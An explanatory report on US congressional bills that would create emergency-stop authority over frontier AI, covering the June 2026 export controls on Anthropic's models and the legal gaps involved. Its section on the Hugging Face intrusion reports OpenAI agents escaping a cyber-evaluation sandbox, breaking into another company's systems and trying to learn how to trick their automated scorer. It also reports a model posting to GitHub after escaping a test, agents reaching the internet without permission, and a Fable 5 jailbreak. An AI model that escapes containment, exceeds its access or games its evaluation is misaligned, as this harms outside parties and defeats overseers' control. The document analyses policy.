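# Bipartisan support for emergency-stop authority over advanced AI in the United States Congress

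## Emergency-stop authority and how it reached Congress

Emergency-stop authority is a federal agency's legal power to order the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to restrict, suspend or shut it down because of a serious incident or imminent danger. An emergency order is a single use of this power against a named developer, and the trigger is the event or finding that the law requires before an order can be issued. As of early December 2026, no federal statute creates such a power specifically for AI. Several bills before Congress would do so, and the leading ones have had sponsors from both parties.

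The best known is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July 2026. The phrase "kill switch" covers two separate parts of the bill. Large developers would have to maintain the technical ability to cut off access to their most powerful models or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to take such steps after a listed type of incident. Either part could exist without the other. For example, the government could have the authority to order a shutdown but find that the company had never built the means to carry it out.

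Abroad, "kill switch" also refers to the fear that Washington could cut foreigners off from American technology. Politico, in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), cited a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on such talk.

An emergency stop differs from a pre-release block, which is a power to keep a model off the market until it passes a test or a regulator approves it. A block requires no emergency, and because the public does not use the model yet, a mistaken block mostly just delays its release. An emergency order can apply to a model that businesses and public services already depend on, so a mistaken one could disrupt them. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this risk, as it would require the Secretary to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown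 capability.

An emergency order applies only to one developer and the model involved in the incident, while its rivals carry on. A general pause on AI development would temporarily stop every developer, or every developer above some size, from building more powerful models. Some of the Act's supporters want to go further than the Act does. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, endorsed the bill as a step in the right direction and added that this larger risk needs more work. His statement appears in the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

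### Terms used in the bills

The bills concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so drafters have mostly used training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, as a stand-in. Two earlier Senate bills set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Kill Switch Act instead covers systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. Biometric Update pointed out in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, its report on the 2025 bill, that better algorithms can produce large gains in capability without a matching rise in computation, so a dangerous model might fall below any such threshold.

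Training produces weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, which is called inference. A developer that serves a model from computers it controls can shut it down by stopping inference while keeping the weights in storage, and the Kill Switch Act would require a developer under an order to preserve them. If the developer has published the weights for anyone to download, the model is called open-weight, and other people can run it on machines the developer cannot control.

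Loss of control means, roughly, that an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or operator in ways they cannot readily correct. Each bill has its own definition, and some are looser. Under the Kill Switch Act, a covered system meets the definition if, outside testing, it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if they have no trouble stopping it.

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. It comes up constantly because Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which leaves the technology under state laws and general-purpose statutes, as Roll Call observed in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes to end debate on most bills. Neither party holds that many seats, so a sponsor who wants a bill to become law normally needs partners in the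 other party.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system", meaning AI models that carry out long chains of actions on computers without a person directing each one. The company did not know whose models they were. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

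Five days later, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research prototype that the company had never intended to release. OpenAI said the intrusion had happened during an internal evaluation of how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The company had reduced the models' usual refusals to help with hacking so that it could measure the most they could do. It had also set up the test environment to keep them off the open internet, but they found a way out and got into Hugging Face's systems. The company called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident".

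Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was forgiving and said there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record compared the two companies' accounts in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and found that they differed materially on how the models first got in.

More details emerged on August 26, when OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published their own analysis of the models' behaviour. Forlini (2026) set out the chronology in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The core of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that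 its own agents were responsible.

The August reports also gave a different motive for the attack. In July, OpenAI had said the models broke in to get the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the roughly 700 agents involved could already manufacture answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting those answers.

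OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, responders traced it to agents in an evaluation, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission.

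This record slightly complicates the argument over emergency-stop authority, because OpenAI could switch its models off. After the incident it deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that, the day before its July 21 announcement, OpenAI had described pausing a different pre-release model that had escaped a test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In late August the company was still holding back some model work by choice, not under a government order. But for about a week in July OpenAI did not know there was something to stop, and a federal agency would have been no better placed to act unless somebody had told it.

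The incident is better evidence for monitoring and compulsory reporting than for a shutdown power. The June alert is more directly relevant to shutdown, because staff had received a warning and only the company running the test could decide whether to halt it.

### A bill older than its occasion

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement and a week after Hugging Face's. Press coverage linked the bill to the hack, and the sponsors encouraged the connection. In its announcement of the bill, Lieu's office cited the hack and claimed that the bill addresses the problems the hack caused.

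The copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a printed footer of July 13, 2026, at 1:07 p.m., three days before Hugging Face made anything public and a week before OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models. The incident therefore cannot have prompted the drafting, though it may have affected the timing of the introduction and the attention the bill received. The other leading House proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) of Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a text dated July 22, but Politico dates the first public version of their plan to within the two months before.

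The incident also fits the Kill Switch Act less closely than the announcement implies. The Act allows emergency orders for a "covered incident", which it defines to exclude anything that occurs in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is testing in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI's models were in an internal evaluation. A test arguably stops being structured once the models are inside another company's servers, particularly since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the text does not settle the point, and a repeat of the July events might not allow an order.

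The sponsors still pressed for the bill. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing, and on August 6 Lieu argued on CNBC that Congress had to pass the bill "this year", according to a report that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) reposted.

### Earlier bipartisan bills

Members of both parties had been writing frontier AI bills together for two years by then, but those bills centered on a power other than emergency-stop authority. In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine sent the leaders of the Senate's AI working group a framework for federal oversight of extreme AI risks. (Jerry Moran is not Nathaniel Moran, the Texas representative behind the Kill Switch Act.) The Office of Sen. Angus King, in *King, Colleagues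 Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), described the framework as the first in Congress to deal only with such risks. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined the four senators in turning it into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Romney introduced on December 19, 2024.

That bill would have let the government block a model before its release. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official. Before releasing a model above the 10^26 threshold, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by the office and submit the results. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days. If it found that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or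 cyber risks to national security, it could prohibit release. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model would have carried up to ten years in prison, and other violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day.

The sponsors promised a "presumption of approval" in their summary, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by the Office of Sen. Maggie Hassan. The bill's text does not use those words, but its structure comes close to them, because a developer that had done its evaluation and given notice could release its model unless the office acted to forbid it. The bill contained no express power to order a model off the market after release. It also had a narrower subject than the later bills. The sponsors were worried about terrorists and hostile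 states misusing AI, and the office could not require developers to test for anything outside the five listed kinds of risk, so the bill did not cover loss of control.

The bill expired with that Congress about two weeks after its introduction. Romney, who was about to retire, had offered it as a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration.

Bipartisan proposals first addressed loss of control in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced in the Senate on September 29, 2025. The bill would require developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold to join a Department of Energy testing program and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Any developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day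 of violation.

The penalty is steep, but the bill gives the federal government less power than the 2024 bill did. Developers must participate, but their models don't have to pass, and the department can't block a release because of bad results or stop a model already in use. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted evidence first, so the program would collect data on adverse incidents, recommend containment measures, and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that changes its safety constraints without authorization and one that subverts shutdown mechanisms. Both reappear in nearly the same words in the Kill Switch Act.

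### The gap the sponsors describe

The complaint behind the current proposals was already in the findings of the 2024 bill, which cited testimony from a September 2023 Senate hearing that the government "may lack authorities to adequately respond" to extreme risks from frontier models. Lieu and Moran are more specific in their announcement, which says that nothing now requires developers of powerful models to keep a functioning ability to intervene when a system behaves dangerously. Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting one down. The announcement also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the bill, as saying that "no law guarantees" that the leading companies can shut a system down.

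Existing law offers remedies after the fact. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, but none of these steps stops a running model.

The government lacks a clear process for emergency stops more than it lacks power. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic suspended access to them for every user. Lieu's office called the controls an awkward use of an export law. In an opinion article supporting the bill, Lieu argued that procedures should be set before an emergency, and objected that current arrangements have no defined risk thresholds and no steps between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

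## How the government has restricted AI models without a new law

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models are the closest the United States has come to an emergency order against an AI developer. The Commerce Department imposed them without a hearing or published criteria, under a law written to control exports of goods and know-how.

### The June export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military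 intelligence*, 2026).

Within three days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, describes a 24-hour scramble that followed.

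Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. He required the company to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026), and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. A "foreign person" here includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees.

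It took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so that night it switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running. Even checking the people who logged in might not have been enough, because many businesses had connected Fable 5 to their own tools. Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a foreign employee could reach the model indirectly through such a tool.

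Americans lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Lutnick had not ordered the company to cut Americans off, and a developer that had verified its users' nationality could have kept serving them.

### What each side said

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The company later tested other models and found that several less capable ones could spot the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own older ones, could reproduce the exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter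 supporting Anthropic's position.

The administration described a much more serious problem. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In his letter, Lutnick instead cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

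In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government's evidence is not public in enough detail to check Anthropic's account.

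Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. These facts don't prove retaliation, but there was no published standard for when a jailbreak justifies a shutdown, so outsiders had little basis for judging the decision.

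### How the controls ended

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, and he exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and those organizations from the controls. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, he withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day.

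In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests.

In the June 30 letter, Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in its models and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", according to the Reuters report in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

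### Export control law

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other provision is a rule in the Export Administration Regulations, which implement the Act. It lets Commerce tell a company that a particular export needs a license because foreign military intelligence might obtain it.

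Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. Commerce has fairly regularly sent these letters, usually in private, to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the method as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. The military intelligence rule covers a set list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner.

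It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Companies still rely on those opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

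The government's best reply may be that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The regulations already let a company share object code, the machine-readable form of a program, with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can, with great effort, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make using a model an export if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not make sharing object code one.

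Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, thought the government's case was at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so some of a model's answers could qualify, such as instructions for building a cyberattack tool. But that argument supports restricting only those answers. To justify cutting off all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute.

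No court decided whether the restrictions were legal. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case once access returned.

Even on the government's reading, export law would not have let Commerce forbid US citizens to use Fable 5 or stop Anthropic's American staff from running it inside the company. This limit matters for loss of control because a dangerous model may not have been released. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. An order like Lutnick's would have barred OpenAI's foreign employees from access to it, but the company could have left it running.

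The regulations also exempt software that is already widely published. An export order would therefore probably fail against an open-weight model, even if the copies could be retrieved.

### Emergency economic powers and defense production

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, the President can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. IEEPA reaches further than export law in one respect, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. A president could try to use it to cut off foreign users of an AI model, or only those in one country.

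A president who used IEEPA to restrict a model would run into the Berman Amendment, an exception that bars controls on "informational materials". A model's answers arguably count as such materials, as Legion argued in its lawsuit. The existing emergency declaration on information technology doesn't help much either, because President Trump issued it in 2019 to keep risky foreign products out of American networks. According to Harvard Law Review, IEEPA is an even shakier basis for the June order than the export regulations.

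The courts have also become less willing to read the Act broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that the administration had imposed under emergency powers. Legion invoked the major questions doctrine, which Rasser describes as central to that ruling. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political importance. IEEPA also could not ordinarily stop an American company from serving American customers or running a model for its own research, because neither use normally involves a foreign interest for a president to regulate.

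The Defense Production Act of 1950 is also an awkward fit, but because its main purpose is to make companies produce things. It lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, and require companies to put defense contracts ahead of other work. He might try to stop a model by directing data centers to give their capacity to defense work, which could deprive the model of computing power whether the public or its developer was using it. That method would be indirect and is untested. The Act also restricts his power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, unless he finds that the material is scarce and critical to national defense.

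In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make frontier AI developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Existing law therefore gives officials strong but legally doubtful power to restrict foreign access to AI models, and no clear power to make a developer stop running a model in the United States. Federal officials have since relied mostly on cooperation, with the June order as a reminder of what they might do if developers refuse.

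### Reviews before release

On June 2, ten days before the June order, Trump signed the executive order that forms the formal basis for cooperation, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section on frontier models gives the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a framework under which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release and agree on "trusted partners" for early access. The instructions bind federal agencies, but developers may decline to take part, and the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance, as Rasser notes.

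In practice, declining carries a risk. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. This is a threat to use the contested June power again, and it may work whether or not a court would uphold that power.

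At least one other developer had already restricted its models at the government's request. On June 26 it limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. According to Mayer Brown, the company called this a "short-term step" toward a wider release. Axios reported on June 27 that OpenAI had been through government reviews and considered them unsustainable.

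Officials have sometimes talked as though approval were required. When the controls on Anthropic ended, Lutnick announced that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) were arguing in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new Senate bill requiring approval before a model's release would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing.

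That goes somewhat further than the record. Officials reviewed some models before release, asked for at least one to be released in stages, and held up Fable 5 after its release until they were satisfied. But the June 2 order does not require approval before release, and a developer that ignored the process would break no rule, though it would risk another letter.

### The September accord and the SI Force

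In late September 2026 the White House and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Amazon, whose researchers prompted the June controls, did not join. The accord contained four commitments but no dates.

The dates came in early December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who had called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" during the dispute over military use. The White House published the deadlines on December 3, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

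| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

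The pledges remain voluntary. The December 31 deadline applies to hiring an auditor, and the companies have not agreed on a date for finishing an audit. They say only that they will "aim" to hold the board meeting. None of the five commitments requires a company to suspend a model if its auditor finds a serious problem, or gives the SI Force power to order a suspension.

Lutnick's June 12 letter is the only measure in this record that legally bound a developer, and he has withdrawn it. Anthropic's June promises are not legally binding, but Lutnick has warned that he may restore the license requirement if the company breaks them.

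### Whether improvised power is enough

One lesson from this record is that Congress does not need to act. Officials heard about a possible danger and got the models offline within about a day. Eighteen days later, the public was about to get Fable 5 back with a tighter safeguard, and Anthropic had promised closer cooperation. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases. An administration that distrusts regulation can reasonably prefer a flexible arrangement to a statute that may be out of date by the time agencies write the rules.

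But June was an easy test of that arrangement, because Anthropic complied the same evening and happened to be unable to keep its American users connected. A company that could verify its users' nationality, or that asked a court to block the order, might have kept its model running. If the danger had come from a model inside a laboratory, the government would have needed a power it does not clearly have.

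The other lesson is that the government has real power over these models and that Congress should set rules for using it. Six days after the order, two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other public models could do the same things, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could return and by what criteria. About five weeks later, Lieu and Obernolte each introduced a bill with a member of the other party.

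They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act prescribes for controls on emerging technologies. Kessler answered at the July hearing that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interagency review that license applications do. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies.

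Anthropic also wants a statute. In its June 12 statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rasser has proposed such a process for emergencies. A specialized agency would have 72 hours to check a reported danger and could then issue a temporary order. The agency would have to justify the order in writing within 30 days, or the order would lapse. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow jailbreak might call for a fix and monitoring while the model stayed online.

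*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, raises a more basic concern about the June order. It argues that every AI model will have vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government now has a kill switch to use whenever one surfaces. A better procedure would not fully resolve this concern, since an agency could follow every step and still shut down a model over a routine flaw. The law would also need to define how serious a danger must be to justify a shutdown. Unless Congress made the new process exclusive, as a clause in the FRONTIER Act is meant to do, a future commerce secretary could bypass it with another export letter.

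## The bills and the developers they cover

Two bills introduced in the House on July 23, 2026, would write an emergency-stop power into law. The Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Commerce Department, whose secretary had improvised the June order. By early December, three more proposals had appeared, all centered on Commerce: a rewritten FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a sponsor, a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill had not become law either.

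The proposals differ about as much in which companies they cover as in what they would let the government do to those companies. One bill can clearly cover a company that another leaves out, sometimes because of a couple of words in a definition.

### The Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA already deals with the kinds of utilities and public services that a shutdown might disrupt, but testing AI models is more the job of CAISI, in the Commerce Department. The bill partly compensates by requiring the Secretary to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, though neither could veto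 it.

The bill would require a developer to maintain a means of shutdown, obey emergency orders, and report any covered incident within 15 days of learning about it. It has no provision for blocking an AI system before release.

Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules requiring a shutdown capability, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a model down. Developers might have to build the mechanism before those standards were available. The emergency section has no waiting period, so as written it would let the Secretary issue an order as soon as the bill became law.

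### The FRONTIER Act, before and after

Obernolte and Trahan's plan first appeared in early June as part of a draft of the much larger Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI later backed the Kill Switch Act, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the preemption. The draft also had sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, guesses that those sections were included for bargaining and calls the FRONTIER Act the core that remained without them.

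*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, likewise traces the bill to the June framework. Its sponsors are three Republicans (Obernolte, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana) and three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia). The House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day they introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on September 17 that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor.

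Most of the FRONTIER Act concerns disclosure and outside checks, and *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart". A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive incident reports and license independent verification organizations, private assessors that would examine the biggest developers at least every six months. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, rather than enforce a fixed level of safety.

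Section 8 contains the emergency-stop authority, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the new Under Secretary but could act without that official's agreement.

Under Section 8, developers could release models without approval. But an order can apply to development, so the Secretary could stop an unreleased model if he found the required risk. The bill also forbids larger developers to develop or operate a frontier model unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is a registration requirement rather than a license, since the statement lists owners, addresses and contacts, and the model does not have to pass a safety test.

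By December 4 Trahan had a revised version of the July bill, but Obernolte had not formally signed on. According to Hashim and colleagues, she said the two were still talking. The July version would have barred states from adding their own rules on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place. It still relies on private assessors and gives the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three Commerce proposals then under consideration because it has no binding federal safety standards.

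### The SAFE and MONITOR Acts

The SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) AI Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah. They published an outline on November 19 and had released a discussion draft by December 4. In the outline's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Sara Jacobs's office, 2026), Beyer said they were still seeking comments and working with the relevant committees, so the text may change before they introduce it.

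SAFE combines an emergency stop with a pre-release block. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate emergency authority, which Jacobs described as "targeted", would cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

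Under SAFE, the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. SAFE would therefore be mostly an emergency-stop law for its first year and a half.

Unlike the other bills, SAFE would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources that go into developing them, and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues believe this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The power is much closer to the general slowdown that some Kill Switch Act supporters want than to an emergency order, because CAISI could apply it to a company that had done nothing wrong.

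Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. His press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it as part of a "major AI safety package". Of the bills in this group, it most plainly blocks models before release, through a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations, while under SAFE the government does the testing itself. No Republican has signed on to the MONITOR Act.

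The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, fits only loosely with the other bills here, since it would require testing but give the Energy Department no power to act on bad results. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on what Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, called "their AI bill". They have sponsored several AI bills together, so this may or may not have been S. 2938.

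| Bill | Sponsors | Date | Lead agency | Kind of power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 29, 2025 | Energy | Compulsory testing before release, with no pass mark | Introduced in the Senate, not enacted |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | July 23, 2026 | Homeland Security | Emergency stop | Introduced in the House, not enacted |
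| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | July 23, 2026 | Commerce | Emergency stop | Referred to two House committees, not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | By December 4, 2026 | Commerce | Power to block dangerous models | No Republican sponsor |
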